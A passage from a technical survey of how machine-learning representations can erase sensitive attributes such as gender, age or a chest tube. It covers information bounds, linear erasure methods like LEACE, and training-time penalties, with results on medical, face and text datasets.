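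Because the eraser computes $Z$ from $X$ alone, $I(Z;X)=I(Z;S)+I(Z;X\mid S)$. Perfect erasure makes the first term zero, and the second can't exceed the uncertainty about $X$ within a group:

$$I(Z;X)\le H(X\mid S)=H(X)-H(S).$$

The last step holds because $X$ determines $S$. Perfect erasure therefore removes at least $H(S)$ bits, the full uncertainty in the attribute. For $k$ independent and evenly split binary attributes, joint erasure removes at least $k$ bits, but marginal erasure can remove less. For example, if $X$ recorded only gender and age band, each coded as 0 or 1, joint erasure would leave no information, while marginal erasure could keep one bit indicating whether the two values differ.

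An eraser that sends each value of $X$ to a single output can reach the bound only if the groups' distributions are permutations of one another, so that every group has the same list of probabilities, possibly for different values. Suppose $X$ takes two values among men, with probabilities 70% and 30%, and two other values among women, with the same probabilities. The eraser can merge the two common values into one output and the two rare values into another. The output then has the same distribution for men and women, and anyone who knows both the output and the person's gender can recover $X$. With several attributes, all the intersectional groups must share the same list of probabilities.

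For groups that don't match, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use an eraser that picks its output at random. Erasure is still perfect, but in their synthetic tests the method kept less information than the bound allows, and they conclude that the bound can't be reached in such cases. That conclusion is too strong if the eraser may use more output values. Suppose $X$ has two possible values in each group, with probabilities of 50% and 50% for men and 75% and 25% for women, and let $Z$ have four equally likely outputs. The eraser maps each of the men's values at random to one of its own two outputs, the women's common value to one of three, and their rare value to the fourth. $Z$ is then independent of gender, and $Z$ and gender together determine $X$, which is all that reaching the bound requires.

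The bound is measured in bits, however, and the number of bits kept about $X$ doesn't determine accuracy on a task. For example, there might be four equally common representations, for healthy men, sick men, healthy women and sick women. An eraser could merge healthy men with healthy women and sick men with sick women, and health could still be predicted perfectly from $Z$. It could instead merge healthy men with sick women and sick men with healthy women, and $Z$ would contain no information about health. Both ways of merging hide gender perfectly and keep one bit about $X$, so if the eraser is designed without reference to the task, nothing in its objective favors the first.

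### Why global and conditional erasure conflict

The unavoidable loss of accuracy comes from the information that the label itself carries about the attribute. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so anyone who knows a patient has a collapsed lung can infer, without seeing the X-ray, that a tube is more likely. Conditional invariance permits this inference and only prevents the representation from revealing more about the attribute than the label does, so it allows perfect prediction of the label whatever the base rates are.

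In November 2026 He and colleagues proved that the linear versions of the two targets are incompatible whenever the label and the attribute are associated. Global linear guardedness requires equal group means overall, and the task-conditional version requires them among people with the same label. Take any linear score computed from a representation that meets the task-conditional version, and let $g_1$ and $g_0$ be its averages among people with positive and negative labels. The average score in a group with base rate $b$ is $g_0+b\,(g_1-g_0)$, so two groups differ by

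$$(b_1-b_0)(g_1-g_0).$$

Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero. If the base rates differ, then $g_1=g_0$, and the score no longer separates positive from negative labels on average. The first section used the same algebra, with acceptance rates instead of average scores, to show that demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds. He and colleagues also prove a version for full independence, so the conflict remains even with a stronger eraser.

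A globally guarded representation that remains useful to linear classifiers must represent the groups differently within a label. Suppose the average score for positive labels exceeds that for negative labels by $d$ in both groups. To equalise the groups' overall averages, the scores of the group with the higher base rate, $b_1$, must shift down by $(b_1-b_0)\,d$ relative to those of the group with the lower base rate, $b_0$.

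Hospital data from He and colleagues show how large this shift can be. The collection has 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute is the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The difference is 77 percentage points, so exact guardedness would leave patients with a collapsed lung and a tube only $0.23\,d$ above patients with neither.

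### Predicting the cost in advance

He and colleagues turned this shift into a prediction of lost accuracy. They assume that scores follow bell curves with the same spread in every combination of label and attribute. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the two labels' averages in standard deviations, again the same in both groups, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative normal distribution. Within either group the AUC is $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt2)$. Write $\beta=b_1-b_0$, with group 1 the one with the higher base rate. Between groups, the AUCs after global erasure are

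$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-\beta)\Delta}{\sqrt2}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1+\beta)\Delta}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

The first cross-group AUC compares positives in group 1 with negatives in group 0, and the second compares positives in group 0 with negatives in group 1. If the within-group AUC is 0.885 and $\beta=0.77$, the first falls to 0.61 and the second rises to 0.98. The loss outweighs the gain because the first comparison is far more common. In the hospital data, it accounts for about 39% of all pairs of one patient with a collapsed lung and one without, while the second accounts for about 0.6%.

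He and colleagues tested the prediction on 85 ordered pairs of attributes from the CelebA face photographs, with base-rate differences of 0 to 68 points. In each pair, they treated one attribute as the task and the other as sensitive. They erased the sensitive attribute from the representations of four general-purpose image encoders with LEACE, which equalises group means while changing the vectors as little as possible. For linear classifiers, the between-group comparisons lowered overall AUC by 0.011 to 0.014 on average, depending on the encoder, and by 0.031 to 0.039 in the third of pairs with the strongest associations. Predictions based only on measurements before erasure were off by about 0.003 on average.

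A custodian can therefore estimate the loss from global erasure before applying it, but only for linear classifiers. Small neural networks lost less than 0.002 on the same comparisons because they could still recover task information that linear classifiers could no longer use after LEACE. They could also recover the sensitive attribute. Among people with the same task label, attackers who knew that label still reached an average AUC of 0.86 to 0.90 after LEACE.

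### Conditional erasure as a cheaper alternative

He and colleagues also propose Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which removes the directions along which group means differ among people with the same task label. It leaves the differences in means that come only from the task label. Fitting it requires both task and attribute labels, but the fitted linear map is the same for everyone, so new patients need neither label. The table gives AUCs on the hospital data for an encoder trained on chest X-rays.

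| | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube from the representation alone, best attacker | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

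TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the loss that LEACE caused for the linear classifier, and leaked about as much as LEACE within each diagnosis. It avoided this loss partly because it preserved the chest tube as a clue, but it was also better than LEACE at telling patients with a collapsed lung from those without when no patient in the comparison had a tube.

TC-LEACE's advantage over LEACE depends on a strong association. On the CelebA pairs, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the between-group loss where associations were strongest, but did slightly worse than LEACE where they were weakest. Over all 85 pairs, the reduction was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

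TC-LEACE deliberately keeps the link between diagnosis and tube, so an attacker with only the representation predicts the tube better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE. The true diagnosis alone would predict the tube with an AUC of 0.886. TC-LEACE also does not protect against nonlinear attackers and, like LEACE, offers no guarantee for new patients. Among new patients, the linear attacker did best on those without a collapsed lung, where the fit had only about 100 images with a tube from which to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. When He and colleagues fitted TC-LEACE on the same vectors they released, the linear attacker did no better than guessing for this encoder.

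That shortage of data gets worse with several attributes. He and colleagues treat one binary attribute and one binary label, but the same counting applies to more attributes. With $k$ binary attributes, there are $2^k$ intersectional groups within each of the two label values. Making the group means equal within each label value can require removing $2^k-1$ directions per label value, or $2(2^k-1)$ in total, whereas guarding each attribute separately requires removing at most $2k$ directions.

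| Binary attributes | Combinations of label and group | Directions removed, attributes separately | Directions removed, attributes jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 32 | 8 | 30 |
| 6 | 128 | 12 | 126 |

A representation with 768 dimensions might still be useful after losing 30 directions, but estimating each direction requires data from enough people. If the hospital split the data by sex and two age bands as well as by chest tube, the 100 or so images behind the weakest estimate would fall into four groups of about 25, though probably less evenly.

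Full conditional invariance can also reduce accuracy when the features are noisy. It makes the labels equally hard to tell apart in every group, and no eraser can add information that a group's images lack. Predictions for every group are therefore no better than the best available for the group whose labels are hardest to tell apart. Each additional attribute splits the groups into smaller ones, and the hardest of these is at least as hard as the hardest group before the split.

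### Differences that may be worth keeping

Some differences between groups are medically real, and removing them could harm patients. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that breast cancer is much more common in women than in men, so a classifier that flags both at the same rate makes avoidable mistakes. The problem grows when one representation is used for many diagnoses. In their simulation, each disease's incidence differed at random between two groups, and a patient's group became easier to identify from the true labels alone as the number of diseases increased.

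Conditional invariance handles differences in prevalence, but Petersen and colleagues argue that it can still erase differences between groups among patients with the same diagnosis. Suppose sick patients in one group tend to have more severe disease. To give the sick patients of both groups the same distribution of representations, the encoder has to give a severe case in one group the same representation as a milder case in the other, so both patients receive the same risk prediction. Patients with similar images can also receive different predictions because of their group, which many people hope invariance will prevent.

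Calibration suffers as well. A risk score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the patients with a score of 0.8 are ill in every group. Suppose a score is four times as common among sick patients as among healthy ones, and conditional invariance makes this ratio the same in both groups. Then 80% of patients with that score are ill in a group where half of all patients are ill, but only 50% are ill in a group where a fifth of all patients are. Petersen and colleagues therefore prefer to equalise error rates directly when equal error rates are the goal, since this does not require identical distributions of risk scores.

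They also suggest that encoding demographic traits might help some patients. A model could learn to represent the aspects of sex or ancestry that matter for a disease on a continuous scale, which might work better than fixed categories for nonbinary or mixed-race patients. They describe this as an idealised picture.

A difference in recorded base rates may not be real. If it comes from how a hospital collected its data, accuracy on those data is the wrong standard, and Petersen and colleagues accept that balancing the training set can then remove the difference. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove that fair representation learning has fundamental limits when test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Any gain in predictive performance would then have to come from a change in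 the data between training and use, as when a model moves to a hospital where the link between chest tubes and collapsed lungs is weaker. Jones and colleagues argue that researchers should analyse the particular biases in a dataset before choosing a method.

Another reply is that most methods do not enforce strict invariance. Petersen and colleagues criticize the strict version, but acknowledge that a milder penalty might discourage a model from encoding more about a group than necessary. They also say that demographic parity can be a reasonable goal when the decision distributes a scarce resource.

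Zhao and Gordon prove a more positive result: groups with similar distributions of representations will have similar error rates, provided that the labels contain little noise and the best decision rule is nearly the same in every group. If the distributions and the rule were identical across groups and the labels had no noise, the base rates would have to be equal too. The guarantee is therefore strongest where the base-rate bound requires no loss of accuracy.

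Privacy is a different reason to erase an attribute. In He and colleagues' study, a hospital wants to share representations for one diagnosis without revealing past treatment, and it may accept some loss of accuracy even if the treatment is medically relevant. He and colleagues recommend conditional erasure for this purpose when treatment and diagnosis are strongly associated, along with access restrictions and data-use agreements if nonlinear attackers are a concern.

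## How do training-time methods remove several attributes together?

Training-time methods remove sensitive attributes while the encoder is still learning its task. They add a penalty $R$ to the task loss, and the penalty grows as the representation depends more strongly on the attributes. For attributes $S_1,\dots,S_k$, designers can add up separate penalties or use a single penalty for the combination:

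$$L_{\text{task}}+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i R(Z,S_i)\qquad\text{or}\qquad L_{\text{task}}+\lambda R\big(Z,(S_1,\dots,S_k)\big).$$

The weights $\lambda$ set the tradeoff between accuracy and removing the attributes. Some methods apply the penalty to the predictions $\hat Y$ instead of the representation $Z$. This can close gaps between groups on one task, but other classifiers that take $Z$ as input may still be able to recover the attributes.

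### One adversary per attribute, or one for the combination

The summed form goes back at least to Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, who trained one adversary per attribute:

$$\min_{\text{encoder, task}}\;\max_{\text{adversaries}}\;\mathrm{CE}(\hat y,y)-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat s_i,s_i).$$

CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error. In practice, the adversaries' gradients backpropagate as usual to the representation, where a "gradient reversal layer" flips their sign.

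The lowest expected cross-entropy that an adversary can reach is $H(S_i\mid Z)$, which equals $H(S_i)-I(Z;S_i)$. The encoder can't change $H(S_i)$, so against perfect adversaries it minimises

$$L_{\text{task}}+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i I(Z;S_i).$$

This sum is zero in the two-coin example, where $Z$ records whether gender and age band differ. Neither adversary can beat a constant guess, and a constant guess doesn't depend on $Z$, so the adversaries give the encoder no gradient away from that pattern. A single adversary that predicts the intersectional group replaces the sum with $\lambda I(Z;S_1,\dots,S_k)$, which is $\lambda$ times one bit in the same example.

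The joint adversary needs much more data because it has to distinguish $2^k$ groups. When a batch contains only a few people from each group, the groups look different by chance. For example, if $Z$ is a fair coin flip independent of the attributes, estimating its mutual information with $m$ groups by counting in a batch of $n$ people still gives about $(m-1)/(2n\ln 2)$ bits on average. With six binary attributes and a batch of 256 people, that is 0.18 bits for the 64 intersectional groups, compared with 0.017 bits for the sum of six separate estimates. Training an encoder to reduce the joint estimate would therefore partly remove chance differences between groups.

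Small groups also have little influence on the joint penalty. If $Z$ reveals exactly who belongs to a group and nothing else, the mutual information is only 0.08 bits when the group is 1% of the population, compared with one bit when it is half.

*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) proposes an adversarial algorithm for data with sparse subgroups and reports that it works well on such data. For future work, it suggests splitting subgroup fairness into contributions from single attributes and small combinations, so that designers could control each separately. This would be a compromise between the summed and joint forms.

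### Choosing the weights

Li and colleagues tested their method on customer reviews from TrustPilot. A model predicted each review's star rating, while adversaries predicted the reviewer's age group (two values), sex (two) and country (five). The table gives percentages.

| Adversaries in training | Rating, F1 score | Age accuracy | Sex accuracy | Country accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 65.3 | 66.9 | 53.4 |
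| Only the one for the attribute shown | 39.9 to 40.2 | 61.1 | 62.9 | 22.1 |
| All three | 40.2 | 61.8 | 62.5 | 28.1 |
| (Guessing the commonest value) | | 57.8 | 62.3 | 20.0 |

Removing all three attributes did not reduce performance on the rating task, but the representation leaked more information about country than when country was the only target. Li and colleagues measured leakage with the same adversaries they used in training, so a probe trained from scratch might recover more. They also didn't test whether the representation revealed combinations of attributes.

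They gave every adversary the same weight, 0.001, but equal weights don't penalize every attribute equally. A country attribute with five equally common values carries 2.3 bits of information, while a binary attribute carries at most one. Tuning a separate weight for each attribute means searching over combinations, because each weight's effect depends on the others. With five candidate values per weight, a full search takes 125 training runs for three attributes and 15,625 for six. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Fairness of Medical Image Classification with Multiple Sensitive Attributes* that the attributes' gradients can also conflict. A joint penalty has only one weight, but the designer then can't penalize a more important attribute more heavily.

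In another experiment, Li and colleagues labelled parts of speech in 600 TrustPilot sentences while removing age and sex. The accuracy gap between older and younger writers fell from 1.5 points to 0.3, and the gap between women and men from 0.2 to 0.1. Accuracy rose in all four groups. On African-American Vernacular English, which the model hadn't seen in training, it rose from 71.7% to 77.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that the adversaries acted as a regulariser, keeping the model from fitting quirks of a very small training set. These gains give little evidence of how removal affects accuracy when data are plentiful.

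### Distance covariance for mixed attributes

An adversary has to learn a new classifier during training, while a statistical penalty can be computed directly from the data. Lee and colleagues use distance covariance, which compares pairs of people. If people who are far apart in their sensitive attributes also tend to be far apart in their predictions, the two are dependent. Let $(\hat Y,S)$, $(\hat Y',S')$ and $(\hat Y'',S'')$ belong to three people drawn at random. The squared distance covariance is

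$$\mathbb E\big[|\hat Y-\hat Y'|\,|S-S'|\big]+\mathbb E|\hat Y-\hat Y'|\;\mathbb E|S-S'|-2\,\mathbb E\big[|\hat Y-\hat Y'|\,|S-S''|\big].$$

This measure is zero exactly when the prediction $\hat Y$ and the sensitive attributes $S$ are independent. It needs only distances, so age can stay a continuous number, and a category such as ethnicity becomes a vector with a 1 in the position of the person's group. The computation required grows with the square of the number of people.

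Lee and colleagues describe three ways to handle several attributes, one of which is to sum a separate distance covariance for each attribute. They do not test this sum, partly because its weights are hard to tune. Their own proposal, concatenated distance covariance (CCdCov), puts all of a person's attributes into one vector and measures straight-line distances between these vectors. It detects dependence on combinations of attributes because straight-line distance is not the sum of the distances on each attribute. If it were, CCdCov would reduce to the summed form. For example, two people who differ on two binary attributes are $\sqrt2$ apart, while their distances on each attribute sum to 2.

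The remaining option, joint distance covariance (JdCov), measures dependence among all the variables at once. For each variable, let $U$ be the negative distance between two people, shifted so that each person's average over all partners is zero. With two attributes,

$$\mathrm{JdCov}^2=\mathbb E[U_{\hat Y}U_1]+\mathbb E[U_{\hat Y}U_2]+\mathbb E[U_1U_2]+\mathbb E[U_{\hat Y}U_1U_2].$$

The next table shows these penalties for two predictions that each leak exactly one bit. The two attributes are independent and evenly split, and all weights are 1.

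| What the prediction reveals | Summed | CCdCov | JdCov | Joint mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Whether gender and age band differ | 0 | 0.07 | 0.125 | 1 |

Both CCdCov and JdCov detect the combination, but they penalise it at most half as heavily as a leak of gender alone. CCdCov also depends on the attributes' units. If age is in years and gender is 0 or 1, an age difference of 30 years far outweighs any difference in gender. Choosing how to scale the attributes therefore brings back some of the problem of choosing a weight for each one.

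JdCov has a different flaw. Lee and colleagues argue that its higher-order dependence terms, such as the one between ethnicity and the prediction and gender taken together, can't reach zero when the attributes are related, which makes training unstable at large $\lambda$. JdCov also includes the term $\mathbb E[U_1U_2]$, which measures dependence between the attributes themselves, such as a link between age and ethnicity in the population. No change to the predictions can remove this dependence, but Lee and colleagues note that the term is harmless in training because it is constant.

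That argument seems too strong. If the predictions are independent of the attribute pair, the last term is the average of $U_{\hat Y}$ times the average of $U_1U_2$. The first average is zero, so only the constant remains, and perfectly fair predictions still minimise JdCov. The instability that Lee and colleagues observed was also small. On data where age and ethnicity were strongly related, their validation-set measure of dependence fell from 0.194 without a penalty to 0.0191 at $\lambda=40$, then rose to 0.0196 at $\lambda=80$.

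Those data came from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The attributes were gender, four ethnic categories and age. A second dataset had 100,000 motor insurance policies. The task was to predict the number of claims, and the attributes were gender and region of residence (ten regions). Gender and region were unrelated in this dataset, and the model didn't receive either as an input. The table gives results on held-out people.

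| | No penalty | CCdCov | JdCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending: accuracy | 66.3% | 63.2% | 64.6% |
| Reoffending: share of variation in predictions that lies between groups | 25.0% | 9.1% | 10.5% |
| Insurance: prediction error (Poisson deviance) | 0.545 | 0.549 | 0.554 |
| Insurance: share of variation in predictions that lies between groups | 8.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The ranking of the two penalties doesn't fit the explanation about related attributes. At similar levels of fairness on the validation data, JdCov was often more accurate on COMPAS, where the attributes were related, and CCdCov was more accurate on the insurance data, where they weren't. On COMPAS, statistical tests still rejected independence after training, which Lee and colleagues expected because they had chosen mild penalties. Differences also persisted among the youngest and oldest defendants. The training data had only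 71 people over 65, five of them men in the "Other" ethnic category.

Shi, Kong and Jiang (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, apply distance covariance (DC) to the representation itself. They concatenate the attributes and minimise

$$L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{DC}(S,Z\mid Y)-\mu\,\mathrm{DC}(Y,Z).$$

The middle term is zero only if $Z$ is independent of the attribute combination among people with the same label, so it targets joint conditional invariance. The last term favors encoders that keep information about the label. It also discourages shrinking $Z$, since halving every vector in $Z$ halves the squared distance covariance with $S$ without hiding any information about $S$.

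Shi and colleagues trained on CelebA face photographs, removing either gender alone or all three of gender, black hair and pale skin. The table gives accuracy (in percent) and the gender gap in true positive rates (in percentage points) for each of four tasks.

| Task | Accuracy: no removal | Accuracy: gender only | Accuracy: all three | Gender gap: no removal | Gender gap: gender only | Gender gap: all three |
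|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 85.0 | 79.5 | 81.8 | 26.7 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Attractive | 78.3 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 40.5 | 2.9 | 13.5 |
| Smiling | 80.5 | 77.8 | 80.3 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Wavy hair | 83.5 | 80.1 | 82.7 | 29.1 | 3.5 | 12.1 |

Removing three attributes reduced accuracy less than removing one, which would be impossible if both encoders had reached exact invariance and the best accuracy it allows. The larger gender gaps suggest that this happened because training removed less of the information about gender when it had to balance three attributes. Shi and colleagues reported gaps only for each attribute separately, so the results don't show whether the joint penalty protected combinations of attributes.

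### Mutual information

Training can penalise the mutual information between the predictions and all the attributes jointly, without an adversary, if the predictions and attributes have few enough values to count. *InfoFair* (2021) minimised an estimate of the mutual information between a model's output and the vector of all the attributes. Kokhlikyan, Alsallakh and colleagues (2022) also reduced mutual information to limit intersectional bias and reported little or no loss of accuracy.

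The more recent MIFair, from Monnier and colleagues, lets the designer choose which kind of gap to close. It minimises $L_{\text{task}}+\eta\,I(S_1,\dots,S_k;B)$, where $B$ is the prediction for demographic parity, the prediction among people with a positive label for equal true positive rates, or whether the prediction is correct for equal accuracy. In each training batch, MIFair adds up the predicted probabilities in every intersectional group and computes the mutual information from these totals. For demographic parity on a yes-or-no task, the penalty is

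$$\sum_g w_g\left[p_g\log\frac{p_g}{\bar p}+(1-p_g)\log\frac{1-p_g}{1-\bar p}\right],$$

where $w_g$ is the group's share of the batch, $p_g$ is its average predicted probability and $\bar p$ is the average for the whole batch.

This is zero when all groups have the same average predicted probability. As with linear guardedness, equal averages don't guarantee equal acceptance rates if the classifier applies a cutoff. They guarantee parity only if the classifier makes each decision at random, accepting with the predicted probability.

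Monnier and colleagues tested MIFair on US census data, predicting high income with race, sex and relationship status as binary attributes. With a strong enough penalty, the rates of positive predictions in all eight groups came within 20 percentage points of one another. They describe this range as commonly accepted, but it still allows large differences. Equal true positive rates were harder to reach. The penalty for them uses only people with high incomes, about a quarter of the data, and the estimates for non-white groups were less reliable. Every batch also has to contain people from every group.

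A comparison with an earlier method used sex and a finer coding of race, which made 20 groups. Under the strongest penalty in that comparison, the average group's distance from the overall rate of positive predictions fell from 5.5 points to 1.0, and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 78.8%. Always predicting a low income is right about 75% of the time, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over that guess. On CelebA, with sex and "chubby" as the attributes and hair colour as the task, the strongest penalty cut the mutual information by 96% and lowered accuracy by 9.1%.

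### Rate distortion

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, compare how spread out the representations are within each group and overall. Their method, FaRM, measures spread by the number of bits needed to store each vector to a precision $\epsilon$. For vectors with $d$ dimensions and average outer product $M=\frac1n\sum_i z_iz_i^\top$, that number is approximately

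$$R(Z)=\tfrac12\log_2\det\!\left(I+\frac{d}{\epsilon^2}M\right).$$

Write $R(Z\mid S_i)$ for the average of this quantity over the groups defined by $S_i$, weighted by group size. When there is a task to preserve, FaRM minimises

$$L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[R(Z)-R(Z\mid S_i)\big].$$

Each bracket is at least zero and equals zero exactly when all groups have the same matrix $M$. Matching these matrices does not guarantee independence, or even equal means. For example, if every woman's representation is $+1$ and every man's is $-1$, then $M=1$ in both groups and the penalty is zero, although the sign reveals everyone's gender.

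For several attributes, FaRM has an N-partition variant, which uses the sum above, and a 1-partition variant. The 1-partition variant combines all the attributes into one vector and counts each person as a member of each of their $N$ marginal groups with weight $1/N$. Despite its name, it doesn't form intersectional groups. The factors of $1/N$ cancel inside the determinant but not in front of it, so the penalty is the N-partition penalty divided by $N$. With two attributes, switching from the N-partition to the 1-partition variant has the same effect as halving $\lambda$.

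Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi tested both variants on PAN16, a collection of tweets labelled with the author's age group and gender. The task was to detect whether a tweet mentions another user. They compared FaRM with an ordinary language model and with AdS, an earlier adversarial method. Leakage is how many points higher a nonlinear probe's F1 score is than the score from always guessing the most common group.

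| | Task F1 | Age leakage | Gender leakage | Leakage of the four combined groups | Age gap in true positive rates | Gender gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 88.6 | 14.9 | 16.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| AdS | 88.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| FaRM, N-partition | 87.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| FaRM, 1-partition | 86.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

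A marginal penalty removed nearly all the measurable information about combinations and lowered the task score by about two points. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi conclude that thoroughly removing each attribute helps to protect intersectional groups. The penalty may remove information about combinations partly because it also pushes the representations into a compact space, which leaves less room for anything except the task. A representation meant for many tasks would have to keep more information. Under the N-partition variant, the gender gap grew while gender leakage fell to zero.

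### Orthogonal subspaces for chest X-rays

Another approach trains a separate encoder to learn the sensitive information, then trains the task encoder to avoid that information. An earlier version reserved separate directions for the task and for the sensitive attribute. With several attributes, that leaves too few dimensions for the task. In a 128-dimensional space, giving each attribute its own 20 dimensions would leave 68 for the task with three attributes and only 8 with six.

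Deng and colleagues avoid this in their method, FCRO, by letting all the attributes share one small subspace. They first train a sensitive encoder to predict race, sex and age, and find the three directions that capture most of the variation in its 128-dimensional output. These three directions captured over 95% of it and left 125 dimensions for the task. The task encoder then minimises

$$L_{\text{task}}+\lambda_c\sum_i\frac{\lVert Q^\top z_i\rVert^2}{\lVert z_i\rVert^2}+\lambda_r L_{\text{row}}.$$

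The columns of $Q$ are the three sensitive directions, so the middle term penalises the share of each task vector's squared length that lies along them. $L_{\text{row}}$ discourages the task features and the sensitive features from varying together by penalising their products, summed over patients.

Neither term guarantees independence. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the two encoders' coordinates need not line up, so the task encoder could store a patient's sex in one of the 125 directions that the middle term doesn't cover. The row term targets linear association at best. If the sensitive features only record gender and age band, a task feature that records whether the two differ has no linear association with either.

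The tests used chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, with fluid around the lungs as the diagnosis. Deng and colleagues resampled the data to make base rates differ by about 12 percentage points on each attribute, up from 1.7 for race, 0.3 for sex and 8.1 for age. The gaps below are the largest differences between groups in true positive or true negative rates, in percentage points.

| | No removal | Adversarial method | FCRO |
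|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.863 | 0.854 | 0.858 |
| Gap across all eight groups | 22.4 | 13.0 | 10.7 |
| Race gap | 5.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Sex gap | 14.2 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Age gap | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

FCRO halved the eight-group gap with a loss of 0.005 in AUC. The remaining gap was still more than three times the gap on any single attribute. Some of that difference is probably noise, since the largest gap among eight small groups tends to be high by chance. Dropping the middle term widened the eight-group gap by 2.4 points, and dropping the row term widened it by 1.8 points.

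### Making a classifier ignore shortcuts

GMBM, from Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, aims to stop a classifier from using unwanted attributes, which is a different goal from removing them. In its first stage, it trains an extra encoder for each unwanted attribute $j$, which produces a vector $b_j$. It adds these vectors to the main representation $h$ and trains the classifier on

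$$h'=h+\sum_j\alpha_j b_j,$$

where the weights $\alpha_j$ are larger for attributes whose vectors point in a similar direction to $h$. Since the extra encoders already supply the unwanted cues, the main encoder has less reason to learn them.

The second stage drops the added vectors from the classifier's input and fine-tunes the main encoder with the loss

$$L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_j\big(\nabla_h L_{\text{task}}\cdot l_j\big)^2,$$

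where $l_j$ is the part of $b_j$ perpendicular to $h$. The penalty is small when a slight movement of $h$ along $l_j$ barely changes the task loss. Dwivedi and colleagues say that this enforces "provable invariance", but they give no proof, and the penalty can be zero while $h$ still encodes the attribute. It also shrinks whenever the classifier is confidently right, whatever cues the classifier relied on, because the gradient of the task loss is then close to zero.

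In the CelebA test, gender was the task label, and the unwanted attributes were lipstick and heavy makeup. GMBM raised accuracy on photographs that contradict the lipstick shortcut, such as women without lipstick, from 89.1% to 94.5%, and on those that contradict the makeup shortcut from 84.7% to 92.0%. On coloured digits where both the digit's colour and the background matched the label 99% of the time in training, accuracy on unbiased test images rose from 25.5% to 74.6%. These gains are possible because the shortcuts fail at test time, so they don't show that removing a person's gender or race would improve accuracy on data like the training data.

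The evidence on bias amplification, which measures how far a model exaggerates associations in the data, is less consistent. On the same digits, an existing amplification score rose from 14.5 to 26.7 (lower is better). Dwivedi and colleagues attribute this rise to the difference between the training and test data. They propose a score that uses only test data, and this score fell from 1.07 to 0.32. On CelebA, it fell only from 0.37 to 0.35.

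### Which methods target the combination

The table classifies each method by its penalty rather than by the groups researchers tested it on. The guarantees assume that training reaches the penalty's minimum on the whole population, which no experiment achieves exactly.

| Method | Penalty applies to | Target | What the minimum guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adversary per attribute (Li and colleagues) | Representation | Marginal | Independence from each attribute, if the adversaries are perfect |
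| One adversary for the intersectional group | Representation | Joint | Independence from the combination, if the adversary is perfect |
| CCdCov and JdCov (Lee and colleagues) | Predictions | Joint | Predictions independent of the combination |
| Deep Fair Learning (Shi and colleagues) | Representation | Joint, among people with the same label | Conditional independence from the combination, if the attribute term reaches zero |
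| MIFair for demographic parity (Monnier and colleagues) | Predictions | Joint | Equal average predicted probabilities in every intersectional group |
| FaRM, both variants (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi) | Representation | Marginal | Equal matrices $M$ across each attribute's groups |
| FCRO (Deng and colleagues) | Representation | Shared features that predict each attribute | No form of independence |
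| GMBM (Dwivedi and colleagues) | Sensitivity of the task loss | Each unwanted attribute separately | No form of independence |

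## Can one representation let users choose which attributes to drop?

The methods in the previous section fix the list of attributes before training, but users of a recommendation service may want different attributes dropped. One person may want film suggestions that ignore her gender, another may want his gender and age ignored, and a third may want both used. With $k$ attributes there are $2^k$ possible requests, including the request to drop nothing, so ten attributes allow 1,024. Zhu, Zhang and Yang (2024) argue in *Adaptive Fair Representation Learning for Personalized Fairness in Recommendations via Information Alignment* that having so many combinations makes it impractical to train and store a model for each one.

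Which attributes should be dropped can also depend on the query. *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion* (Kumar, Lesota and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a search engine that should ignore gender when someone asks how to become a CEO, but may need it when someone asks about the earliest symptoms of pregnancy.

### A filter for each attribute

Bose and Hamilton (2019), in *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, proposed an early solution for data that form a network, such as users linked to the films they have rated. An encoder gives each user and film a vector, and the system uses the vectors of a user and a film to predict a missing link between them.

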